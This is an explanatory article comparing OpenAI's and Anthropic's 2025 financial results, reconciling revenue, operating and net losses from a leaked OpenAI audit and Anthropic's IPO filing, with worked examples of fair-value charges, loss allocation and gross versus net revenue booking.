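# OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 financial results compared

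## The two sets of figures and how they became public

OpenAI and Anthropic are San Francisco companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. Neither had shares on a stock exchange in 2025, so neither had to publish its accounts, and outsiders learned what the two had earned and lost that year only between June and October 2026. These are the main figures:

| 2025, in billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic |
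| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 13.07 | about 4.6 |
| Operating loss | 20.92 | 8.06 |
| Net loss | 60.35 | about 42 |

Zitron (2026) published the OpenAI figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* after seeing the company's audited accounts. The Anthropic figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), a news report on a draft of the prospectus Anthropic was preparing for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

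Headlines about the two companies used different kinds of loss. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, and TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) both led with OpenAI's operating loss, rounded to $21 billion. The $42 billion in headlines about Anthropic is a net loss. Anthropic lost less than OpenAI on both operating loss and net loss, although comparing the two headline figures makes its loss look twice as large. Another OpenAI figure in circulation, $38.5 billion, is the net loss attributable to the company, which is what remains of its $60.35 billion net loss after subtracting other owners' shares.

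OpenAI's best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot with more than 900 million weekly users. TechSpot put the number of paying subscribers at only about 50 million. Anthropic sells its Claude models mainly to businesses. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 of these businesses were each paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year by the time of its public filing.

### Revenue, operating loss and net loss

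Revenue is what a company earned from customers in a period under accounting rules. The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business, excluding financing items, exceed revenue. The net loss takes everything into account, including interest and changes in the value of financial instruments.

Suppose a small software firm earns $100 from its customers in a year and spends $160 on wages, servers and advertising. Its operating loss is $60. The firm also pays $5 of interest on a loan. It had earlier raised money by issuing a note that the holder can swap for shares, and the note is now worth $85 more because the shares have risen in value. The firm records that increase as a loss, although no money changes hands. Its net loss is therefore $150, which would make the business look far worse than it is to anyone who read only that figure.

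OpenAI and Anthropic each had a large charge of the same kind as the $85 charge, which is why their net losses are much bigger than their operating losses.

The reported figures are consistent with these definitions. Reuters gave Anthropic's operating expenses as $12.65 billion. Subtracting the $8.06 billion operating loss leaves $4.59 billion, which fits revenue of "nearly $4.6 billion". OpenAI's costs of $34 billion minus its revenue of $13.07 billion give a loss of $20.93 billion, which differs from the reported loss by $0.01 billion because of rounding.

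### The OpenAI leak

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At* and is one of the AI industry's harsher critics, reported on 15 June 2026 that he had viewed audited financial documents from OpenAI covering 2024 and 2025. His short post contained little argument. It listed figures for each year and gave some details of what OpenAI had paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power.

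The leaked documents reached the public through a critic, Zitron, but the *Financial Times*, which has no stake in his case, verified them independently and ran its own story. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relayed the newspaper's figures of $34 billion in spending and $13 billion in revenue. About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development and close to $6 billion to sales and marketing, which matches Zitron's figures of $19.18 billion and $5.73 billion. This agreement is good evidence that the documents are genuine and that Zitron copied them correctly, but it is not a second audit, because a newspaper cannot go through OpenAI's bank records.

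Tolomia (2026) noted in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* that OpenAI declined to comment. This is little help in judging whether the figures were accurate or slightly wrong, because the company was preparing its own share offering, and US securities law gives any company in that position strong reasons to say little about its finances outside the official documents.

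Two days after the leak, Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* that her first inclination was to reserve judgment on figures she had not seen herself, and that the final versions would probably come out within months, when OpenAI went public. Waiting was sensible in June, but OpenAI has since postponed its offering to 2027, and the official figures have still not appeared.

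OpenAI's losses also could not be compared with Anthropic's at that point, because Anthropic's losses and expenses, Garfinkle wrote, "remain distinctly unknown". For Anthropic, she could give only a valuation of $965 billion and a run-rate of about $47 billion. A run-rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, so this one reflected revenue in the spring of 2026, not 2025.

### Anthropic's draft and its public filing

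Anthropic's figures stayed unknown to the public for another three months, although the company had already given them to a regulator. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. For a first offering, the company usually files Form S-1, which includes the prospectus, a document describing its business, risks and accounts for investors.

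A company normally submits the first version of its S-1 to the SEC as a confidential draft. The agency's staff send back questions and objections, and the company revises the draft, sometimes over several rounds. This lets the company find out what the regulator will object to, or drop the offering, before competitors and customers see its finances. If it goes ahead, it has to file the S-1 publicly at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of meetings at which it pitches the shares to large investors.

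Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June 2026, two weeks before the OpenAI leak. It announced the submission in a two-paragraph notice that contained no financial figures. Anthropic said that it had not yet set the price or number of shares, and that the draft gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. It published the notice under SEC Rule 135, which allows a company to announce a planned offering but little more.

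On 28 September Reuters reported the contents of a draft prospectus it had seen, including revenue, expenses and both losses for 2025. Anthropic declined to comment, as OpenAI had in June. Other outlets picked the story up within a day. Dina (2026) said in *We must pay Google the difference* that his publication had not seen the prospectus, and Nolan (2026) credited the Reuters review in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*. Both gave the operating loss as $8.06 billion, whereas Reuters had written "more than $8 billion" in its main story. For a month, everything the public knew about Anthropic's 2025 results came from one news agency's reading of one unpublished document, though the wide coverage made the figures look better confirmed than they were.

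Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October, and the press led with the newest figures. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion, both for the first six months of 2026. Neither figure belongs in a comparison of 2025 results, and the loss is easy to mistake for an annual one.

For comparison, her article also gives results for the first half of 2025, when Anthropic had revenue of $1.2 billion and an operating loss of $2.1 billion. If the full-year figures from the draft are right, subtraction gives revenue of about $3.4 billion and an operating loss of about $6 billion for the second half. That is plausible for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but it doesn't confirm the full-year figures in the table, which still depend on the Reuters report.

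Figures in a draft can change. The long-term contracts for computing capacity came to $518 billion in the draft and $630 billion in Tully's count from the public filing. But those contracts are future commitments, and a company can sign new ones between drafts. Results for a year that ended nine months earlier are much less likely to change, especially once an auditor has reported on them.

### What an audit and a filed S-1 add

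In an audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly, in all important respects, under the accounting rules. The auditors test samples of transactions, ask banks and customers to confirm balances, and question management's estimates, such as the value it puts on a convertible note. They aim for reasonable assurance, so they can miss errors and well-hidden fraud. Their opinion on the annual accounts does not cover whether the business is a good one, or a run-rate that an executive mentions in an interview.

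OpenAI's leaked figures are more trustworthy than the usual leak from an investor pitch, mainly because they come from audited statements. However, the audit covers the complete statements, including the explanatory notes, and an accurate excerpt can still leave out a note needed to understand a figure. Anthropic's annual figures have also been audited, since an S-1 must include audited annual accounts and the SEC's staff expect an auditor's report even with a confidential draft.

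The S-1 adds legal liability to an audit. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue for their losses if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one that readers needed, and they do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defenses. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability only by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, and the auditor is liable for the accounts it certified. Because they could all lose money if the document is inaccurate, they pay lawyers to review it before anyone outside sees it.

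This liability applies to the text as it stands when the registration takes effect, so it does not cover a confidential draft. The version of 26 October was not final either. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic warned that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The cover also carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that it is a crime to claim otherwise. In their review, SEC staff press a company to disclose what the rules require, and the threat of lawsuits pushes it to be accurate. Anthropic could not sell shares until the registration took effect, and it priced its offering on 18 November.

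Nobody has taken on that kind of responsibility for the OpenAI figures. OpenAI did not publish them, and a member of the public who reads them in a newsletter has no claim against the company if they are wrong. If the accounts behind the figures were false and OpenAI had shown them to its private investors, those investors could sue for fraud. They would generally have to prove that the company knew the accounts were false or was reckless about it, which makes a fraud case much harder to win than one under section 11.

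Liability also leads companies to disclose things they would rather leave out of a press release. The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 takes up about 94 pages, by Nolan's count. The company estimated in the filing that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules.

### What readers can check

Anthropic's S-1, which Tully put at over 400 pages, is on the SEC's website. Anyone can download it and use the accounts and their notes to check a newspaper's figure for 2025 or look up what a cost line includes.

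For OpenAI there are only the lines that Zitron chose to publish. They cover more than the headline figures:

- revenue, four categories of cost and the operating loss, for 2024 and 2025
- the steps from the operating loss to the net loss, and from there to the part attributable to the company
- total assets at the end of 2025 of just over $50 billion, almost half of it in cash
- $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft during 2025, split by type, with smaller sums that Microsoft and the Japanese investor SoftBank paid to OpenAI

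The figures are at least consistent with one another. The four cost categories for 2025 add up to $33.98 billion, compared with a stated total of $34 billion, and the Microsoft items add up to $17.2 billion. A copying error in these figures is therefore unlikely.

Zitron's post has no breakdown of revenue by product, no full cash flow statement and none of the notes to the accounts. The 2024 accounts assign $3.74 billion of the net loss to "noncontrolling members capital", and Zitron wrote that it was unclear what this meant and that he would not speculate. The notes in a public filing would normally explain such an item. Tolomia pointed out that OpenAI has never released audited accounts to the public. Until it files its own S-1, questions like this one will stay open for anyone outside the company.

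## Choosing which loss to compare

The operating loss is the best basis for comparing the two companies' 2025 results. The larger losses in some headlines come from the same accounts, and a few additions and subtractions lead from one measure to the next:

| 2025, in billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating loss | 20.92 | 8.06 |
| Plus: fair-value charge | 41.55 | about 34 |
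| Less: other items (calculated) | 2.12 | too small to show |
| Net loss | 60.35 | about 42 |
| Less: loss assigned to other owners | 21.82 | none reported |
| Net loss attributable to the company | 38.53 | about 42, if it has no other owners |

A fair-value charge is a non-cash loss that a company records when financing that can turn into shares becomes more valuable. The OpenAI amounts come from Zitron. The Anthropic amounts come from the Reuters report on the draft prospectus, as relayed by Dina and in Almazora's (2026) *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

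OpenAI's operating loss and fair-value charge add up to $62.47 billion, which is $2.12 billion more than its net loss, so the remaining items must have been a net gain of that size. Zitron mentioned interest income and interest expense among them but gave no breakdown. Reuters rounded Anthropic's charge and net loss to the nearest billion or so, which could hide a gain or loss of a few hundred million dollars.

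The charge was about twice OpenAI's operating loss and more than four times Anthropic's. As a result, OpenAI's operating loss is 2.6 times Anthropic's, but its net loss is only 1.4 times as large.

### How a higher valuation becomes a loss

Suppose a company has 9 million shares, worth $10 each. It borrows $10 million from an investor and gives her a note that she can exchange for 1 million new shares whenever she likes. On the first day those shares would be worth $10 million, the same as the loan.

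The business does well, and a year later investors are buying its existing shares at $40. The noteholder can now claim shares worth $40 million. The company still carries the note as a debt, so it raises the recorded debt from $10 million to $40 million and reports the $30 million increase as a loss, although it has paid nobody. If its revenue exactly covered its costs that year, it would report an operating result of zero and a net loss of $30 million, caused entirely by the rise in its share price.

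The next year the price slips to $35, and the company records a gain. Then the noteholder takes her shares.

| Event | Share price | Note in the accounts | Gain or loss | Cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company issues the note | $10 | $10 million | none | $10 million comes in |
| Share price rises | $40 | $40 million | $30 million loss | none |
| Share price slips | $35 | $35 million | $5 million gain | none |
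| Noteholder takes shares | $35 | zero | none | none |

The example ignores interest and the extra value of being able to choose later. If the investor had asked for repayment instead of shares, the company would have owed her the $10 million it borrowed, however large the debt in its accounts had become.

When the noteholder takes her shares, $35 million moves from the company's debts to its shareholders' equity. The losses the company recorded in earlier years stay in its accumulated deficit, the running total of its past losses. But the charges stop, because a company does not record a loss when its own shares become more valuable.

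Many convertible notes never produce a charge like this, because US accounting rules let companies carry them at roughly the amount of the loan. A company revalues a note, or the conversion right inside it, only if it has chosen that method or the note's terms require it.

Amazon alone put $8 billion into such notes from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of what other companies' filings disclose about Anthropic. Anthropic's charge was larger in the second half of 2025 than in the first. For the first half, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026), a Reuters story, reports a net loss of $13 billion, and Nolan reports an operating loss of $2.1 billion. If the charge explains nearly all of the difference between net and operating losses, it was about $11 billion in the first half and about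 $23 billion in the second.

### OpenAI's convertible interests

OpenAI's charge came from an unusual form of ownership. Until October 2025, its investors held convertible interests, rights that could later become shares, instead of conventional equity. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times* story, explained that US accounting rules treated these rights as liabilities. OpenAI therefore had to revalue them as its valuation climbed, just as the company in the example revalued its note. The charge also covers warrants, which let the holder buy shares at a set price and gain value when the shares do.

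In October 2025 OpenAI completed its restructuring into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Its investors could then hold ordinary stock.

The $41.55 billion loss built up because OpenAI became more valuable while its investors' rights still counted as debts. Zitron wrote that the conversion to a for-profit company led to the loss, but this is slightly wrong, since the restructuring stopped the loss from growing. If OpenAI had restructured a year earlier, its investors would have made the same gains in 2025, but most or all of the charge would not appear in its accounts.

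Asianet Newsable reported that a person familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* the charge was unlikely to recur. That should be true of the convertible interests, but any warrants that OpenAI still counts as a liability could bring further gains or losses.

### The $30 billion and $8 billion figures

The same source put the charge at roughly $30 billion, and many reports used that number instead of the $41.55 billion in the accounts. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, 赵's Chinese account of the *Financial Times* story, gives both. In it, the source's $30 billion covers the investors' rights, and the documents' $41.5 billion covers convertible interests and warrants together.

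Only the figure in the documents is consistent with the rest of the accounts. Adding $30 billion to OpenAI's operating loss gives $50.92 billion, which is more than $9 billion short of its net loss.

The source may have been describing only the convertible interests, in which case the warrants account for the other $11.55 billion. Or the source may have meant the effect on the loss attributable to OpenAI, after other owners had taken their part of the charge. The source was explaining why that loss rose by about $33 billion between 2024 and 2025. Zitron's excerpt does not split the charge, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right, but neither changes the net loss.

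The $30 billion figure also helped spread a misleading account of OpenAI's operating loss. Sina's *OpenAI 2025年营收130亿美元 净亏390亿美元* (2026) subtracted $30 billion from a net loss of $39 billion and put OpenAI's actual operating loss at about $8 billion. The subtraction gives $9 billion, and the audited accounts show an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

The $8 billion figure seems to have come from the *Financial Times* report. As 赵 described it, the figure excludes share-based pay, computing credits from Microsoft and other non-cash items, as well as the fair-value charge. Getting from $20.92 billion to $8 billion requires leaving out about $13 billion of costs that belong in the operating loss.

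Anthropic's operating loss of $8.06 billion includes pay in shares. Comparing it with the OpenAI figure that leaves out such pay would make the two companies' losses look misleadingly equal.

### Losses assigned to other owners

A company can control a business without owning all of it. Suppose a hotel group owns 70% of a hotel, a local family owns the other 30%, and the hotel loses $10 million in a year. Because the group controls the hotel, it has to include all of the hotel's revenue and costs, and therefore the whole $10 million loss, in its own accounts. It then assigns $3 million of the loss to the family and reports the other $7 million as attributable to the group. This split doesn't change the hotel's costs or its total loss.

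OpenAI did the same with $21.82 billion of its 2025 net loss. Of that, $17.87 billion went to what the accounts call "noncontrolling members capital" and $3.95 billion went to holders of "redeemable noncontrolling interests". Noncontrolling interests are stakes held by owners other than the parent company, and they are redeemable if the holder can, in some circumstances, make the company buy them back.

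The assignment only divides OpenAI's net loss among its owners and removed no costs in either year. For 2025, costs are still $34 billion and the net loss is still $60.35 billion. Zitron, who had found the same item unclear in the 2024 accounts, mistakenly described this step as "removing $17.87 billion in costs". Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* correctly treats the two amounts as accounting allocations, separate from the fair-value charge, but does not settle what they mean either.

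It is less clear who the other owners were. "Members" is the legal term for the owners of a limited liability company, and OpenAI ran much of its business through such companies before the restructuring. The members were therefore probably outside investors and staff who held stakes in those companies rather than in the parent.

Some news reports skipped this step. Quartz (2026) cited the $41.55 billion charge to explain how an operating loss of $20.92 billion became a net loss of $38.5 billion. But the operating loss and the charge add up to $62.47 billion, and Quartz didn't explain the $24 billion difference.

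### The "nearly 8X" headline

Zitron's headline said that OpenAI's losses had increased "nearly 8X" in 2025. The *Financial Times* also reported a nearly eightfold rise. Both were describing the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which grew much faster than its operating loss. For Anthropic, The Next Web's *Anthropic is targeting an IPO the size of the largest ever* gives the 2024 net loss, and the multiples in the last column are calculations:

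| In billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI, net loss | 8.84 | 60.35 | 6.8 |
| OpenAI, net loss attributable to the company | 5.09 | 38.53 | 7.6 |
| Anthropic, operating loss | 2.98 | 8.06 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic, net loss | 8.3 | about 42 | about 5 |

OpenAI's operating loss in 2024 was only $0.06 billion smaller than its net loss, so any gains and charges below the operating line nearly cancelled out. In 2025, the net loss also included the fair-value charge and rose sharply.

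OpenAI also assigned a smaller share of its loss to other owners in 2025 (36%) than in 2024 (42%). As a result, the attributable loss increased 7.6 times rather than 6.8 times. If the restructuring turned many of the other owners into shareholders of the parent, their share should shrink again in 2026. The attributable loss would then rise even if the business lost no more than before.

Anthropic's operating loss grew slightly faster than OpenAI's, from a much lower starting point, but its net loss grew more slowly, about fivefold compared with nearly eightfold. This is partly because Anthropic already had large non-operating losses in 2024, when its net loss was about $5.3 billion more than its operating loss. Comparing only net losses would therefore make it seem that OpenAI's finances had worsened much faster.

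### Which company lost more

OpenAI had a larger operating loss and a larger net loss than Anthropic. But its net loss attributable to the company was about 8% smaller, at $38.53 billion compared with about $42 billion for Anthropic.

The reversal holds only if Anthropic has no other owners to whom it assigns losses, and it probably has no sizable ones. Dina and Almazora's accounts of the draft give a single net loss and mention no such assignment. On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic describes several classes of stock, all in Anthropic, PBC, the company selling shares to the public. One class, the non-voting Class N, belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". Partners who own stock in the parent share its losses as shareholders, so Anthropic has no reason to assign them a separate portion.

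This is good evidence about the main investors, but it doesn't rule out a partly owned subsidiary. Such a subsidiary would have to account for more than $3 billion of the 2025 loss to change the order, which seems unlikely.

Even if the order is right, it is a poor guide to which business lost more money. OpenAI's attributable loss is lower because other owners bore $21.82 billion of a larger total loss. Attributable loss is useful to shareholders in the parent company, who bear only their company's share of the total, and companies use it to calculate loss per share.

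### The case for the operating loss

The operating loss suits a comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic as businesses because it measures how far each was from covering its own costs. Accounting rules define it much the same way for both companies, and it does not depend on how many other owners either has.

The fair-value charge, by contrast, depends on how a company raised its money, how it accounts for that money and when its investors exchange their rights for shares. Two companies with the same products, customers and staff would report very different net losses if one had sold ordinary shares and the other had issued convertible notes.

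The charge can also hide an improvement in the business. Anthropic's operating loss shrank in the first half of 2026, yet its net loss reached $80.7 billion because its notes had risen so much in value. When the public filing appeared, an analyst at PitchBook, which collects data on private companies, said in an interview that such charges were distinct from the costs of running the business, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026).

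In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts "loss" in quotation marks, attributes the loss to "the stock going up" and calls Anthropic profitable, citing the $3.9 billion of cash its operations brought in during the first half of 2026. That may be fair for those six months, but it would be wrong for 2025, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion even after excluding the whole fair-value charge.

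The operating loss is also an imperfect measure, because it includes pay in shares, which uses no cash, and leaves out interest on debt. A company that borrows heavily could therefore look healthier than it is. For OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, the omission makes little difference, because the items left out, other than the fair-value charge, were small or, in OpenAI's case, a net gain.

### What the charge means for shareholders

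The fair-value charge is a non-cash loss, but it still matters because existing shareholders bear it through dilution. When a company issues new shares, each existing share represents a smaller fraction of the company.

In the convertible note example, the original owners hold 9 million shares. Once the noteholder takes her 1 million, they own 90% of the company. At $40 a share, the company is worth $400 million and their 90% is worth $360 million. If the company had taken an ordinary $10 million loan, they would still own all of it, and their stake would be worth $390 million after subtracting the debt. The convertible note therefore leaves them $30 million worse off than the loan would have, which equals the loss the company recorded when the price reached $40.

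The charge measures a real transfer of value from the existing owners to the people who had provided convertible financing when the company was worth less. For those owners, $34 billion at Anthropic and $41.55 billion at OpenAI are large amounts, even though neither company had to pay them out.

However, selling ordinary shares has the same effect on existing owners without causing a charge. If the company in the example had sold the investor 1 million shares for $10 million at the start, the original owners would have been just as badly off once the shares reached $40, but its accounts would have shown no loss. A larger fair-value charge is therefore weak evidence that one company diluted its owners more than another. OpenAI and Anthropic may differ mainly in how much of their funding was convertible, and for how long.

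Cape Fear Advisors wrote in its article on Anthropic, "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge." This is true of the convertible note in the example, but Cape Fear also applies it to a $12.3 billion gain that Amazon reported for the first quarter of 2026. Most of that gain came from preferred stock Amazon already held in Anthropic, and a company doesn't normally record a loss when its own preferred stock rises in value. Amazon's gain therefore doesn't necessarily appear as a charge in Anthropic's accounts, so adding up investors' gains is an unreliable way to estimate Anthropic's charge.

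How much the charge matters to shareholders also depends on when they bought. People who owned Anthropic stock while the notes were gaining value gave up part of the company's growth to the noteholders. The charge is not an additional cost to later buyers if the price they pay already accounts for the noteholders' shares. Mowshowitz wrote that the notes behind the 2026 charge were "already de facto converted", which would put most buyers in Anthropic's offering in this later group.

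The number of shares is a better guide to dilution than the charge, as long as it includes every share that noteholders, warrant holders and employees could still claim. A prospectus normally contains the information needed to calculate that number. OpenAI has not published one, and Zitron's excerpt from its accounts includes no share count.

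## Comparing revenue and growth

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, about 2.9 times Anthropic's $4.585 billion. The Anthropic figure comes from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended S-1, and matches the "nearly $4.6 billion" that Reuters found in the draft. The two companies record some sales differently. If both had used the same method, OpenAI's lead in 2025 would have been slightly larger. But Anthropic grew much faster and overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026.

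### Gross and net booking

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell some of their AI through cloud companies, which rent out computing power and also sell other firms' software. A business that already rents computing power from Amazon, for example, can buy Claude through the same account. Amazon keeps part of the payment and Anthropic gets the rest.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service in this way. The cloud company keeps $20, and running the model costs the AI company $50. The AI company can record the sale gross, at the full price, or net of the cloud company's cut:

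| | Gross booking | Net booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Less: cloud company's cut | $20 | already left out |
| Less: cost of running the model | $50 | $50 |
| Profit on the sale | $30 | $30 |

In this example, gross booking increases revenue by 25% but does not change profit. Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues therefore requires adjusting for this difference, but comparing their operating losses does not.

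Under US accounting rules, how a company records a sale depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. The company in control is the principal and records the full price. Any other company involved in the sale is an agent and records only its share. A supermarket is the principal when it sells bread, while a website that earns a commission on hotel rooms is an agent for the hotel. In less obvious cases, accountants look at who has to make sure the service works and who sets the price.

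Anthropic regards itself as the principal and records the full value of Claude sales made through its partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI records only its share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that the SEC and large investors would look closely at Anthropic's decision to record the full value.

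Both methods can be correct, because the companies have different contracts with their partners. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that even "two companies with the same business model" can reach different conclusions. Anthropic's 2025 total was nearly the same in the September draft and the November amendment, so it did not switch to net booking while the SEC was reviewing its filing. This is weak evidence that SEC staff accepted the method, since they do not formally approve a company's accounting.

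### OpenAI's accusation

The difference became a public dispute in April 2026, when a memo to OpenAI's staff leaked. In it, Denise Dresser, the company's chief revenue officer, called Anthropic's run-rate "inflated", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* reports that she objected to how Anthropic accounted for its revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google.

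Dresser estimated that Anthropic's accounting method overstated its run-rate by about $8 billion. Gizmodo pointed out that subtracting this would lower Anthropic's run-rate from $30 billion to $22 billion, below OpenAI's, which was then around $24 billion.

Anthropic had no immediate comment on the memo. Its main defense is that it acts as the principal. A person familiar with its finances later told Axios that booking sales net would lower its revenue by only 6% to 10%. On a run-rate of $30 billion, that is $1.8 billion to $3 billion.

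Dresser and the anonymous source both had reasons to favor their own figures, but Dresser's is harder to believe. An overstatement of $8 billion would mean that cloud companies kept 27% of Anthropic's total revenue. If half of its sales went through them, they would have kept 53 cents of every dollar those customers paid.

Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships may give a stricter limit on the cloud companies' cut. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports $3.17 billion of this spending in the first half of 2026. That was 19% of revenue. Anthropic records the cut as an expense, according to Axios, and partnership spending seems the most likely place for it. If it is there, the cut was at most 19% of revenue, and probably well below that, because the total also includes advertising and other selling costs. Dresser was right that gross booking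 makes Anthropic's revenue look larger beside OpenAI's, but her estimate of the effect was probably too high.

Reducing Anthropic's 2025 revenue by 6% to 10% would bring it to between $4.1 billion and $4.3 billion. OpenAI's revenue would be 3.0 to 3.2 times as large, instead of 2.9 times. This assumes cloud companies kept about the same share of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 as in 2026.

Putting OpenAI on a gross basis instead gives a similar answer but requires more guesswork. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025. If all of this was OpenAI's share of sales made by Microsoft, and the share was one fifth, customers would have paid Microsoft about $1.5 billion. Booking those sales gross would raise OpenAI's revenue to about $14.3 billion, or 3.1 times Anthropic's.

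### Revenue earned in 2025 and year-end run-rates

A growing company's run-rate can be far higher than its revenue for the year. Suppose a firm earns $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on, up to $12 million in December. Its revenue for the year is $78 million, but its run-rate at the end of December is 12 times $12 million, or $144 million. It will earn that amount the next year only if monthly revenue stays at December's level.

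The gap was about as wide at OpenAI and Anthropic:

| In billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue earned in 2025 | 13.07 | 4.59 |
| Run-rate at the end of 2025 | almost 24 (calculated) | about 9 (Sacra's estimate) |
| Run-rate as a multiple of revenue | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The OpenAI run-rate is calculated from TechSpot's report that monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion at the end of 2025. It is consistent with the company's revenue in the first three months of 2026, which was roughly $5.7 billion, or $1.9 billion a month, according to a report by The Information cited in *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026).

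Sacra's estimate for Anthropic is also plausible. The company's revenue was $2.545 billion in the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.04 billion for the last three, an annual rate of about $8.2 billion. Sales were rising quickly, so December's revenue was probably above the quarter's monthly average.

Comparing one company's run-rate with the other's revenue can give a seriously distorted picture of their relative size. Anthropic's year-end run-rate of $9 billion was 69% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but Anthropic's own 2025 revenue was only 35% of OpenAI's.

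No accounting rule defines a run-rate. Smalera notes that some companies base theirs on recent bookings, the value of contracts customers have just signed, instead of revenue. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate theirs in roughly similar ways. The main difference between their run-rates is therefore again whether they record revenue gross or net.

### Payments from investors and large customers

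SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, and Microsoft paid it $303 million. Together, these payments came to $1.17 billion, about 9% of OpenAI's revenue. Both companies are also large investors in OpenAI.

When a company sells to its own investors, some of the money may just move back and forth between them. An investor can put $1 billion into a company, which then spends part of it on filling the investor's orders. The sale is genuine if the investor needs the product, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a customer with no stake in the company, because the investor also profits when the revenue makes the company's shares look more valuable.

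The $1.17 billion that Zitron reported SoftBank and Microsoft had paid OpenAI is too small to change the comparison. Without it, OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $11.9 billion, still 2.6 times Anthropic's. Zitron did not report that OpenAI had recorded all of the money as revenue for the year, so the payments made up at most 9% of its revenue. OpenAI paid Microsoft far more than it received from Microsoft.

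Anthropic also has investors among its customers. Almazora listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, suppliers, resellers and competitors of Anthropic. Press accounts of Anthropic's filing don't give the amounts of their 2025 purchases, so there is no Anthropic figure to compare with OpenAI's 9%.

Anthropic depended more on a few buyers. Two customers, which the draft prospectus did not name, supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) put each at 12%, or about $550 million. Accounting rules require companies to disclose when one customer supplies 10% or more of their revenue, but not to name that customer.

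Some investors have guessed that the two are Cursor, a coding tool, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. 程 finds this plausible because both products offer Claude and programming is one of Claude's strongest uses, but stresses that it is speculation. If the guess is right, Anthropic's largest customers could replace Claude fairly easily, because both products also offer competitors' models. A Microsoft subsidiary would also have supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, a larger share than the 9% OpenAI received from its two investors combined, although Microsoft did not agree to invest in Anthropic until November 2025.

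Anthropic became less dependent on its two largest customers as it grew. No customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, although the five largest still supplied about a quarter.

### Subscriptions and usage-based sales

OpenAI gets much of its revenue from monthly ChatGPT subscriptions. The split between consumers and businesses in 2025 is not public, but later figures give a rough idea. Business sales doubled in three months to about half of OpenAI's $10 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Businesses therefore supplied about $2.5 billion of the previous quarter's $6.7 billion, which leaves about 63% for consumers. The consumer share in 2025 was probably at least as high, since OpenAI's push to sell to businesses came later.

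Anthropic mostly charges business customers for the amount of text Claude reads and writes, so a programmer who leaves Claude working on a large project all day costs her employer more than one who asks it a few questions. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these sales brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 80% of revenue. Subscriptions supplied most of the rest.

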